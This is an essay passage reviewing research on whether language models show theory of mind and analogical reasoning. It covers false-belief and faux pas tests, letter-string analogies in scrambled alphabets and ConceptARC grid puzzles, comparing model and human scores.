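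Li and Kim consider it settled that such networks can represent grammaticality. It is less clear whether the networks use that information. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a feature researchers can read from a network's internal activity sometimes contributes little to what the network does, and Li and Kim have not yet traced how the networks place a sentence on one side of the boundary or the other.

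## Stories about other minds: faux pas and false-belief tests

Psychologists usually test theory of mind by telling a story and asking what someone in it knows or believes, whereas a grammar test needs only a sentence or two. A model has to follow the story, understand the question and choose an answer, and it may do one of these badly and the others well.

In the best-known false-belief test, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out playing, his mother moves it to a green one. A child who hears the story must say where Maxi will look when he comes home. The answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move, so the child must set aside what she knows. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts how Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried a version of this story in the early 1980s.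 None of the children aged three to four answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Psychologists still disagree about the youngest children. Some hold that even infants under two pass when the test doesn't rely on complex language, while others hold that only a test in language measures real understanding of false beliefs.

A faux pas test uses a story in which a character's remark accidentally offends someone. In an example from Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Participants must say whether anyone said something they should not have, identify the remark, answer a comprehension question about a detail of the story, and say whether Lisa knew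 the curtains were new. The correct answer to the last question is no in every story of this kind, because a speaker who knew would be rude rather than tactless.

### Five tests, three models

Strachan and colleagues gave people and chatbots both tests, along with one on irony, one on hints, and one called "strange stories", which asks why a character says or does something that is not literally true. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, all from 2023 and now outdated. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. About 50 people took each test, and follow-up experiments brought the total number of people to 1,907. Four of the tests were already public, so the researchers also wrote new items for them with the same logic but different details, in case the models had memorised the originals.

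| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hints | Above people | No clear difference | Below |
| Strange stories | Above people | No clear difference | Below |
| Faux pas | Below people | Far below | Above |

The faux pas results in the last row are odd. GPT-4 did worse than people there, though it matched or beat them in every other row. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, answered every faux pas story correctly in all but one of its chats.

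### Asking which explanation is likelier

The GPT models recognised that Lisa's remark would hurt Jill. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, they usually answered that the story did not make this clear. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's errors. It might be unable to work out what the speaker knew. It might produce the right explanation along with several others but be unable to rank them. Or it might rank them correctly and still not give a definite answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to assert things without evidence. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. With this wording, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items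 and still missed the faux pas on about 9%.

A model that always answered "didn't know" would get full marks on both the old question and the new one. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), a referee had complained that the correct answers varied too little. The referee had asked GPT-4, without supplying a story, whether someone in the story had said something they should not have said, and GPT-4 almost always answered yes.

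Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, but he is confident when he meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a reunion. In the faux pas ending, Amanda tells him about an awkward poet from her English class and says she hopes the poet won't turn up. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she has recognised him. A model that follows the story should change its answer with the ending.

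GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral ending, and "knew" more often after the question about poetry. It declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers to the neutral endings, but in only 6 of 90 after a faux pas. The 900 people who took the test showed the same shifts but guessed much more readily, expressing uncertainty in only 28 of 303 answers to the neutral endings.

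LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral ending, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. It never expressed uncertainty, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, even when nobody had made one. Strachan and colleagues call its superiority over people "illusory" and suspect a bias towards attributing ignorance. The superiority does seem illusory, but the model was somewhat sensitive to the stories, and the evidence that it ignored signs of knowledge is statistically weak. The researchers had added LLaMA 2 only after another referee asked for an openly available model, so both the misleading score and the control that exposed it resulted from peer review.

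### Whether caution is part of the ability

GPT-4's caution lowered its performance, since its score rose when the question no longer asked for certainty. This meets the first of Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions for excusing a low score. GPT-4 still declined to choose after nearly half of the neutral endings, so the new wording did not simply force it to choose.

GPT-4's original answer is also easy to defend, because no sentence in the story reveals what Lisa knew. One referee agreed with GPT-4 about a different story, in which a guest says he dislikes apple pie and may or may not know that his hosts have made one. Only 78% of the human participants gave the official answer for the pie story, compared with 92% for the curtain story.

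People had trouble with the questions too. The original scoring rule requires all four answers to be correct, but a sizeable minority of people answered no to the first, according to the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They took it as a question about blame, and reasoned that a speaker who did not know had done nothing wrong. Strachan and colleagues therefore counted only the last answer. People no longer lost marks for reading a question in an unintended way, but GPT-4 still lost them for taking "did she know?" literally. The change did not create GPT-4's deficit, however, since people outscored both GPT models under either rule.

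A further check in the supplement complicates the caution theory. If GPT-4 had worked out the most likely explanation and was holding it back, we might expect it to have mentioned that explanation as one possibility. The researchers rescored the original answers, giving credit whenever a model mentioned that the speaker might not have known, but the scores hardly rose. GPT-4 may have stopped once it noticed that the story did not settle the matter, and made the inference only when the new question required it. Strachan and colleagues accept something close to this, writing that the GPT models do not make such inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty.

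The referee who wanted more varied answers also pointed out that a cautious model should fail the hinting test, since it also requires guessing from incomplete information. Strachan and colleagues reply that a model can speculate freely when explaining a hint but must commit to an answer on the faux pas question. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The second condition, conceptual independence, depends on what the ability is taken to include. Strachan and colleagues argue that people think about other minds in order to act, so they find social uncertainty unpleasant and settle on the most likely interpretation. On that view, someone who never settles on an interpretation lacks an important part of the ability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar distinction by Riemer and colleagues (2024) between literal theory of mind (predicting what others think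 or do) and functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to the prediction). For example, a language model may correctly predict that an opponent who always plays rock will do so again, but then play scissors, where a person would play paper.

The faux pas question is only about what Lisa knew, so it tests literal theory of mind, and caution is an auxiliary factor for that ability. The high score on the reworded question cannot show that GPT-4 would treat Lisa or Jill sensibly in a conversation. In another experiment that van Duijn and colleagues mention, GPT-4 could explain that two players with conflicting preferences should take turns, but it did not take turns when it played the game.

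### Beliefs in the probabilities

Instead of asking questions, Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to different completions. This kept the models' caution from affecting the results and let the researchers include base models that struggle with the question format. They tested 17 openly available models, both base models and versions with further training.

In one of their stories, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study. The text ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the researchers check whether the model gives "hall" or "study" the higher probability. The correct answer is "hall" if Ed did not see the move and "study" if he did. Half of the versions end instead with "Ed goes to get the keys from the", which does not mention a mental state. Varying the ending, the character's knowledge and the order of the two places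 in every combination produced 192 versions of the 12 stories.

The researchers searched the training data of one model family, OLMo 2, and found no copies of the stories. The accuracy of the OLMo 2 base models was as follows.

| What Ed saw | Ending | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not see the move | "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
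| Did not see the move | "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| Saw the move | "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| Saw the move | "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

Across the 17 models, the word "thinks" improved accuracy on false beliefs and reduced it on true ones. When Ed watched the keys being moved, the 13-billion-parameter model usually chose their old location. A researcher who tested only false beliefs, and only with the word "thinks", would miss this error and conclude that the model had nearly mastered the test.

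Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure or know that Bo did not go; otherwise they would say "knows". The word "thinks" may therefore steer a model towards the place where the object is not. To test this, the researchers calculated how the internal activity of a trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model differed between the two endings. Adding that difference while the model processed a "goes to get" ending made it more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones, much as the word "thinks" did.

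In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the association with "thinks" looks like an interfering mechanism when Ed saw the move. When he did not, the association leads to the right answer, but the model may not be tracking his belief at all. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude only that the association can help or hinder real reasoning about beliefs, not that such reasoning is absent. They did not test the models with questions about the same stories, so their results cannot show how much ability the question format hides.

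They also propose crediting a model with theory of mind only if it scores the same for true and false beliefs. People do not quite meet that standard. Adults find the true-belief versions of these stories somewhat harder, and the word "thinks" misleads them too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people on the same 192 texts. The effect of "thinks" on people was close to the middle of the range for models, but people responded more strongly than models to whether the character had seen the move. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 of the models responded to this reliably, and the best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people.

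### Small changes to familiar stories

The most influential evidence against theory of mind in language models came from altering stories that a model had already answered correctly. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on theory-of-mind tests as nine-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer became wrong. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out.

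Ullman compared the probabilities of different completions, as Kosinski had. The wrong answers are that Sam expects chocolate and that the person the question is about expects the cat to be in its old place.

| Alteration | Probability of the wrong answer after "believes" or "thinks" | Probability after another wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
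| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to announce the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The other wordings were "She loves eating" for Sam and "will look for the cat" for John and Mark. They always made the wrong answer less likely, which fits what Kouwenhoven and colleagues later found about "thinks". But wording explains only part of the failure. GPT-3.5 preferred the right answer with the transparent bag, but the wrong answer remained more probable in the other seven of the eight cases. An extra space could also affect the result. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed the "loves eating" version with the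 transparent bag, but later found that the prompt had two spaces before one of its sentences.

Shapira and colleagues, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), likewise found that small changes made models fail questions they had previously answered correctly. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because it has probably memorised the easy products.

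This argument assumes that anyone with theory of mind would pass the altered stories. Strachan and colleagues tested that assumption on 757 people, using new stories with four of Ullman's alterations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was on them rather than in them, and when the person who moved it had announced the move. People also failed the first two, often predicting that a character would look where the character had left the object even though its new place was in plain view. People did well on the announced move, so of these three alterations, only that one can distinguish the models from people.

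Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story of the transparent container step by step to find out where models went wrong. They conclude that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's altered stories. Only part of the missing inference is clearly an auxiliary factor, independent of theory of mind. The model needs to know that light passes through clear plastic, which is a fact about materials, but it also needs to know that people come to know what they can see, which is a rather basic fact about minds. A prompt that states both therefore supplies some of the understanding the test is meant to measure.

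### Newer models

Later tests use new and more varied stories. Van Duijn and colleagues describe ExploreToM (2024), a program that searches for stories that are difficult for models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly better than chance on its stories. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Ullman had refused to publish a generator of altered stories because a model could learn to pass them without it being clear what the model had learned. In ToMATO (2025), which draws its questions from conversations between models, even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs.

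Longer reasoning has not reliably improved performance. Gong and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks tended to fall as models wrote more reasoning, and that making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason harder could lower their scores. Kim and colleagues (2025) used a more structured procedure, in which models proposed several hypotheses about what a character believed and reweighed them as the character acted. These models outperformed leading reasoning models of the time on several benchmarks while using shorter reasoning.

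All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and Trott and colleagues left out closed models. The results therefore don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still get the transparent bag or the phone call about the cat wrong.

Ullman expected that some future model would pass the tests, but argued that passing would not necessarily show that it could reason about other minds. One can accept the tests as valid for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because children learn from far less text and we have reason to think they are built differently from the machine. If the objection were only that the machine uses a different method, Millière and Rathkopf would call it mechanistic chauvinism. A better reason for doubt, from Ullman's multiplication example, is that a collection of memorised cases will fail on some new story. Researchers can look for that failure,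 as long as they also give the new story to people.

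## Letter-string analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle about the order of the alphabet. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s to study how people make analogies when they need very little outside knowledge. The puzzles suit language models for the same reason, but the alphabet appears so often in training text that a model might answer correctly just by continuing a familiar sequence. Researchers have therefore repeated the puzzles with scrambled alphabets, much as Ullman altered familiar stories. The models' scores fell while people's hardly changed, but researchers disagree about what this shows.

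### One problem in two alphabets

A scrambled alphabet that both sides have used comes from Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), an early challenge to the claim that language models can reason by analogy:

| Places | Letters |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 13 | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| 14 to 26 | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |

Replacing every letter in the puzzle above with the one in the same position in this list gives a new puzzle: if x y l k changes to x y l w, how should t n j r change?

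| Step | Normal alphabet | Scrambled alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find what changed | The last letter, from d to e | The last letter, from k to w |
| Measure the change (positions needed) | e comes one place after d | k is 4th and w is 5th, so one place |
| Make the same change in the new string (positions needed) | l becomes m | r is 12th, so it becomes the 13th letter, q |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

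A solver can do the second and third steps from memory in the normal alphabet, but has to consult the list in the scrambled one. When the letters are one place apart, the solver only has to see which letter comes next. A harder version uses steps of two places, so the solver has to count. For example, if q a h v becomes q a h m, then k w b f becomes k w b t.

These puzzles have no single correct answer. Someone who changes i j k l to i j k e is following the rule "replace the last letter with e", which fits the example. Researchers mark this as an error because most people prefer the more abstract rule.

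### From better than students to worse than people

The debate began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared people with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The letter-string puzzles involved six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. GPT-3 had no training on the puzzles, yet it outperformed the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on most types. It also did well on digit matrices, which are number grids with a missing cell to fill in. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2023. A replication with the same title (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) confirmed the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly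 available model.

Hodel and West replied that these methods could not prove such an ability, partly because similar problems might be available online. GPT-3 did much worse when they scrambled the alphabet or used larger steps between letters.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and created two alphabets of ten symbols each. They recruited 136 people online, who each solved 14 problems. Across all the alphabets, people scored 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level, but the models' accuracy fell when the letters moved and fell sharply again when symbols replaced them.

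In the normal alphabet, GPT-3 scored about as well as in the original study, but the online participants did better than the students had, so GPT-3 no longer beat the average person even there. The difference between the two groups might be due to the people or to the procedure. Unlike the models, the participants also saw a solved example first. Lewis and Mitchell did try a prompt modelled on the human instructions, including a solved example, but a much shorter prompt from Hodel and West gave all three models better scores.

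Their longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), raised the number of letter-string participants to 263. It also added problems in which the new string differs from the example in up to three further ways, such as being longer, running backwards or having an x between its letters. The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets used at each level.

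| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3's figure for one difference excludes the symbol alphabets, on which people's accuracy also dropped substantially, so the comparison with people's figure unfairly favors GPT-3. People coped with a new alphabet only while the puzzles stayed simple. One further difference more than halved their score, but nobody would conclude from this that people cannot reason by analogy.

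### What each side infers

Lewis and Mitchell took their method from Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which introduced "counterfactual tasks". These require the same reasoning procedure as a familiar task but under changed conditions, such as an unfamiliar alphabet. A system with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar material should do worse on the new version. On the simple puzzles, people did about equally well on both versions and the models did worse on the new one, so Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the generality of human analogy-making.

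The inference depends on the two versions making the same demands apart from familiarity. The human results support this assumption only for people, because the new alphabet may also add a task demand for a language model.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that counting is such a demand. To solve a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet, they say, a model must convert the letters into positions, and language models are known to count badly. If the models fail only because they miscount, their failure is not evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. If this explanation is right, a model should do well once something else does the counting.

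Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested the prediction with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They used Hodel and West's alphabet, with steps of one and two places, and compared the model with 99 people on the one-step problems and 97 others on the two-step problems. The version of their paper published in 2025 gives GPT-4's accuracy without code as 21.7%, far below that of people. With code, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from people (p = 0.92).

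Nobody told the model to use code or mentioned positions. In a transcript of the k w b f problem, it used code to look up the letters' positions, described the rule in words and then wrote more code to find the answer. Webb and colleagues say the code only converted letters into positions, but in this transcript the code also moved the last letter two places along.

In the first comparison, the two versions of the model differed in more than their ability to count. The researchers had told the plain model to give only an answer, while the version with code could reason at length in writing and was asked again whenever it declined to answer. The published paper therefore added two controls. When the plain model could reason in writing, it improved (p = 0.004) but still scored well below people. When the version with code was told not to run code, its accuracy was 22.5%, about the same as the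 plain model's, so its advantage did depend on running code.

The model's mistakes also support the counting explanation. In the 2024 version of the experiment, ten problems required extending a sequence by a step of two, and the model got nine of them wrong. In those nine, it assumed a step of one and didn't use code to measure it. It used code on the tenth and got it right.

The model is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising answers. Hodel and West's problems were online before the model's training cutoff, but it did almost as well with a new scrambled alphabet.

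### Is finding the next letter a separate task?

Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, which is what they meant to test. The solver doesn't need to know that b is the 6th letter and p the 21st. Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the original puzzles so that arithmetic with letters would play no part, but adding code brings it back.

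Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could find neighbouring letters, by giving each model an alphabet and asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 averaged at least 97% accuracy, even for letters that had moved. This considerably weakens the counting explanation, because the simple puzzles in their study used steps of one place, for which finding the neighbour is enough.

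Webb and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4 could state the distance between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, though the distances were never more than two places. Guessing within that range would do better. The two results are compatible because a model can name the letter after k by finding k in the list and copying what follows. To solve the puzzle, it must first identify w as the letter after k, and in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment it had to do this without any written working. GPT-4 may have been able to do each step separately but not combine them in a single answer. That would be a computational bottleneck rather than a difficulty with counting itself, but written reasoning should then have closed the gap, and it closed only part of it.

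Millière and Rathkopf side largely with Webb and colleagues. They accept that keeping track of positions is an auxiliary demand for people too, but suggest that it matters less for people because they can look back at the alphabet. However, the model also has the alphabet in its prompt throughout, so any asymmetry must lie in how reliably people and models can use it. The demand also seems to affect people, since those who had the two-step problems did significantly worse than those who had the one-step problems.

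Counting meets the first of Millière and Rathkopf's conditions for excusing a low score, since removing the need to count raised performance. It less clearly meets the second, conceptual independence from the ability being tested. Working out that v and m are two places apart looks like clerical work that a person could delegate and still solve the analogy. But seeing that w stands to k as q stands to r, in an alphabet one has just seen, is close to what most people would mean by solving the analogy. Counting is therefore a better excuse for low scores on two-step problems than on the one-step problems on which Lewis and Mitchell based their conclusion.

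### Does the code tool belong to the ability?

The original study's claim was about GPT-3 without tools. GPT-4 with a code tool is a different system, so its success cannot show that GPT-3 had a general ability. But it can help show why GPT-4 has difficulty without the tool. Similarly, a student who fails a physics exam but passes with a calculator probably understood the physics and made arithmetic mistakes.

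This comparison assumes that the tool leaves the main problem intact, which is doubtful here. Once the code turns the letters into numbers, x y l k → x y l w becomes 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, a very familiar kind of problem. The code has therefore removed the unfamiliar order that Lewis and Mitchell introduced on purpose. Webb and colleagues answer that the model chose this translation itself, and that people also solve new problems by turning them into ones they know, which is arguably what analogy is for. They accept that people do not need code to count the items in a list. Objecting to the tool only because people do not use one would be close to mechanistic chauvinism, but the objection about lost novelty would also apply to a person with a computer.

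The result is evidence that the combined system can recognise an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one in a different form. It is weaker evidence about whether the model alone can reason over a new letter order. A better test would give the model alone a list of the letters with their positions, so that it would not have to count but would still have to solve the rest of the problem.

The tool also helped more with some kinds of problems than with others. In the 2024 version, the model with code correctly answered 40 of 60 one-step problems and 30 of 60 two-step problems. It failed all 20 problems that asked it to repair a broken sequence and 14 of the 20 sorting problems. Lewis and Mitchell attribute this to number patterns being less useful there. The scoring rule also contributed, because it counted answers based on other valid rules as errors. One example sorts x k l y w into x y l k w,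 but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applying that swap to h r q a j gives h a q r j instead of the expected j r q a h. Of the 20 failed repairs, 16 followed a valid alternative rule of this kind. In the published version, such rules account for 38% of the model's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

### Grids and stories

Lewis and Mitchell tried several variations that need no counting, which the models should have coped with if counting were the whole problem. In the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank cell from its usual place at the bottom right or replaced the digits with symbols.

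| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 percentage points, and counting letters cannot explain the drop. The models may have been relying on a method that works only for the last cell, where a model can fill the blank by continuing the text, as it learned to do in training. To fill an earlier blank, it has to go back and work out what is missing. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had not misunderstood the layout. A solver that can complete a pattern only at its end has a rather narrow grasp of patterns, even if the moved blank could be called a task demand.

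On the grids, however, the models did almost as well with symbols as with digits. Lewis and Mitchell had left out the problems in which numbers increase or decrease, because the symbols had no order. Unfamiliar characters alone therefore did not cause the trouble with the symbol alphabets. The need to follow an unfamiliar order is a more likely cause.

The story problems involve no counting. In one, a mule sees some pears that look rotten, wants to check, and cannot reach them. The solver must choose which of two other stories is more analogous. In the right one, a girl suspects some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and cannot afford them. In the wrong one, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides they are probably boring.

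GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories so their sentences no longer resembled those of the original, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell note that 18 stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4's larger drop is more than chance.

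These results show that GPT-4 was less consistent than people, but not that it was worse at recognising analogies. Its average was higher than theirs on the original stories and slightly higher on the rewritten ones. A preference for the first answer is an auxiliary factor, and researchers can cancel it out by presenting the answers in both orders. Sourati and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence against the models. They collected more than 1,000 story problems, and according to Lewis and Mitchell, people were substantially more accurate than every model tested, especially when the analogous stories had little in common on the surface. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes the same pattern and suggests that it reflects limits in abstraction.

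### Children and newer models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and several newer models on short letter strings. They used the same five problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols, and presented the Greek letters and symbols to the children as "secret code" letters. The table gives average accuracy for people and for four 2024 models, each the best from its company.

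| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models at least roughly matched the children in the Latin alphabet but fell well below them with the symbols. When Stevenson and colleagues looked into why, they found that the models could solve a puzzle in any alphabet if it only involved repeating a letter, but had trouble if it involved going back one place or forward two in the list of symbols. This fits the explanation that the models struggle because the order is unfamiliar, since a solver can repeat a symbol without knowing where it comes in the list.

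But Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets when the researchers asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another, so its difficulty with the puzzles was not just an inability to find positions. In a small additional trial, the researchers put the symbols in the order of their standard computer codes, and Claude 3.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 72%. Counting is no easier in that order, but the order may be more familiar from training text. This result favours Lewis and Mitchell's explanation, though GPT-4o did not improve.

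Some features of the experiment may have lowered the models' scores. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. They also kept the earlier puzzles in the conversation so that models could learn during the test, as people can. This usually helped, but in a small comparison, Llama's accuracy on the symbol puzzles was 20% when the earlier puzzles were kept and 43% when they were removed. Even the higher figure was below Llama's score in the Latin alphabet.

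Small models can have trouble even with the normal alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two of them largely solved next-letter puzzles after two worked examples, but did worse on previous-letter puzzles. One, a Gemma model, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly, but correctly changed the other letter only 23.6% of the time.

None of these studies tested a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, on a scrambled alphabet. A review from May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, still relies on the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for letter strings. The nearest evidence on reasoning models comes from text versions of matrix puzzles in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). On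 samples of 100 problems, OpenAI's o1 scored 88% when the values had a range of 10 and 86% in a variant with a range of 1,000. Its score on the arithmetic part fell further, from 79.7% to 68.2%, which is roughly what we would expect if o1 were weaker at calculation than at finding the pattern. However, the variant made the numbers larger and did not put them in an unfamiliar order, as a scrambled alphabet does with letters. We don't yet know whether the reasoning models of late 2026 still do worse than eight-year-olds with a list of symbols.

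## Visual puzzles given as numbers: ARC and ConceptARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that people see as coloured grids and most AI models receive as arrays of digits. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, begins with a few demonstrations, pairs of grids that show a pattern before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Grids have between 1 and 30 cells on each side and up to ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

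Chollet wanted people and machines to start from the same knowledge, so he based the ARC tasks on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that the world consists of lasting objects, a sense of small numbers, and simple geometry like symmetry and containment. Mitchell notes that psychologists dispute whether this knowledge is innate, though adults clearly have it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, quote Chollet's claim that ARC "enables fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". That claim assumes a model can apply the same knowledge to digits that a person applies to a picture.

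### One puzzle in two forms

Here is an invented demonstration in ARC's usual code, where 0 stands for black, 2 for red and 7 for orange:

```
Before      After
0 2 0 0     0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0     0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
0 0 7 0     0 0 7 0
0 0 7 0     0 0 7 0
```

A person looking at the coloured version sees a red bar above an orange bar, and then only the orange one. The obvious rule is "remove the top object". A language model reads the rows as a single sequence. The two red cells touch in the picture, but three 0s separate them in the sequence, and in a grid 30 cells wide, 29 cells would. The model has to use the row breaks to work out that the two cells form a bar.

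In other ways the digits are easier. They give the exact colour of every cell, whereas a person copying a large picture has to count squares. Digits also have an order, which colours lack. Because 2 is less than 7, the rule "remove the smaller digit" fits this demonstration as well as "remove the top object". If the new grid has a blue bar (1) above a yellow one (4), both rules give the right answer. If it has a cyan bar (8) above a yellow one (4), the digit rule removes the wrong bar. An evaluator who used only the blue and yellow grid could not tell which rule the solver had found.

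### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Soon after the 2024 ARC competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of 100 unpublished ARC tasks at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. To test whether scores like these reflect humanlike abstraction, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 problems.

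Beger and colleagues tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025 and now outdated. The models received the problems either as digits or as images, and replied with a rule in plain English and a grid of digits. In some conditions they could also write and run Python code. The researchers ran o3 at low and medium effort, and gave the other two models a reasoning budget close to o3's medium setting. Each model had one attempt at each problem.

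The human data came from a 2023 study by ConceptARC's creators, who recruited participants online. They saw pictures and coloured in their answers with a grid editor, whereas the models in the image condition had to turn colours into digits. The participants got 73% of the grids right.

| | Digits | Digits, with code | Images | Images, with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
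| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

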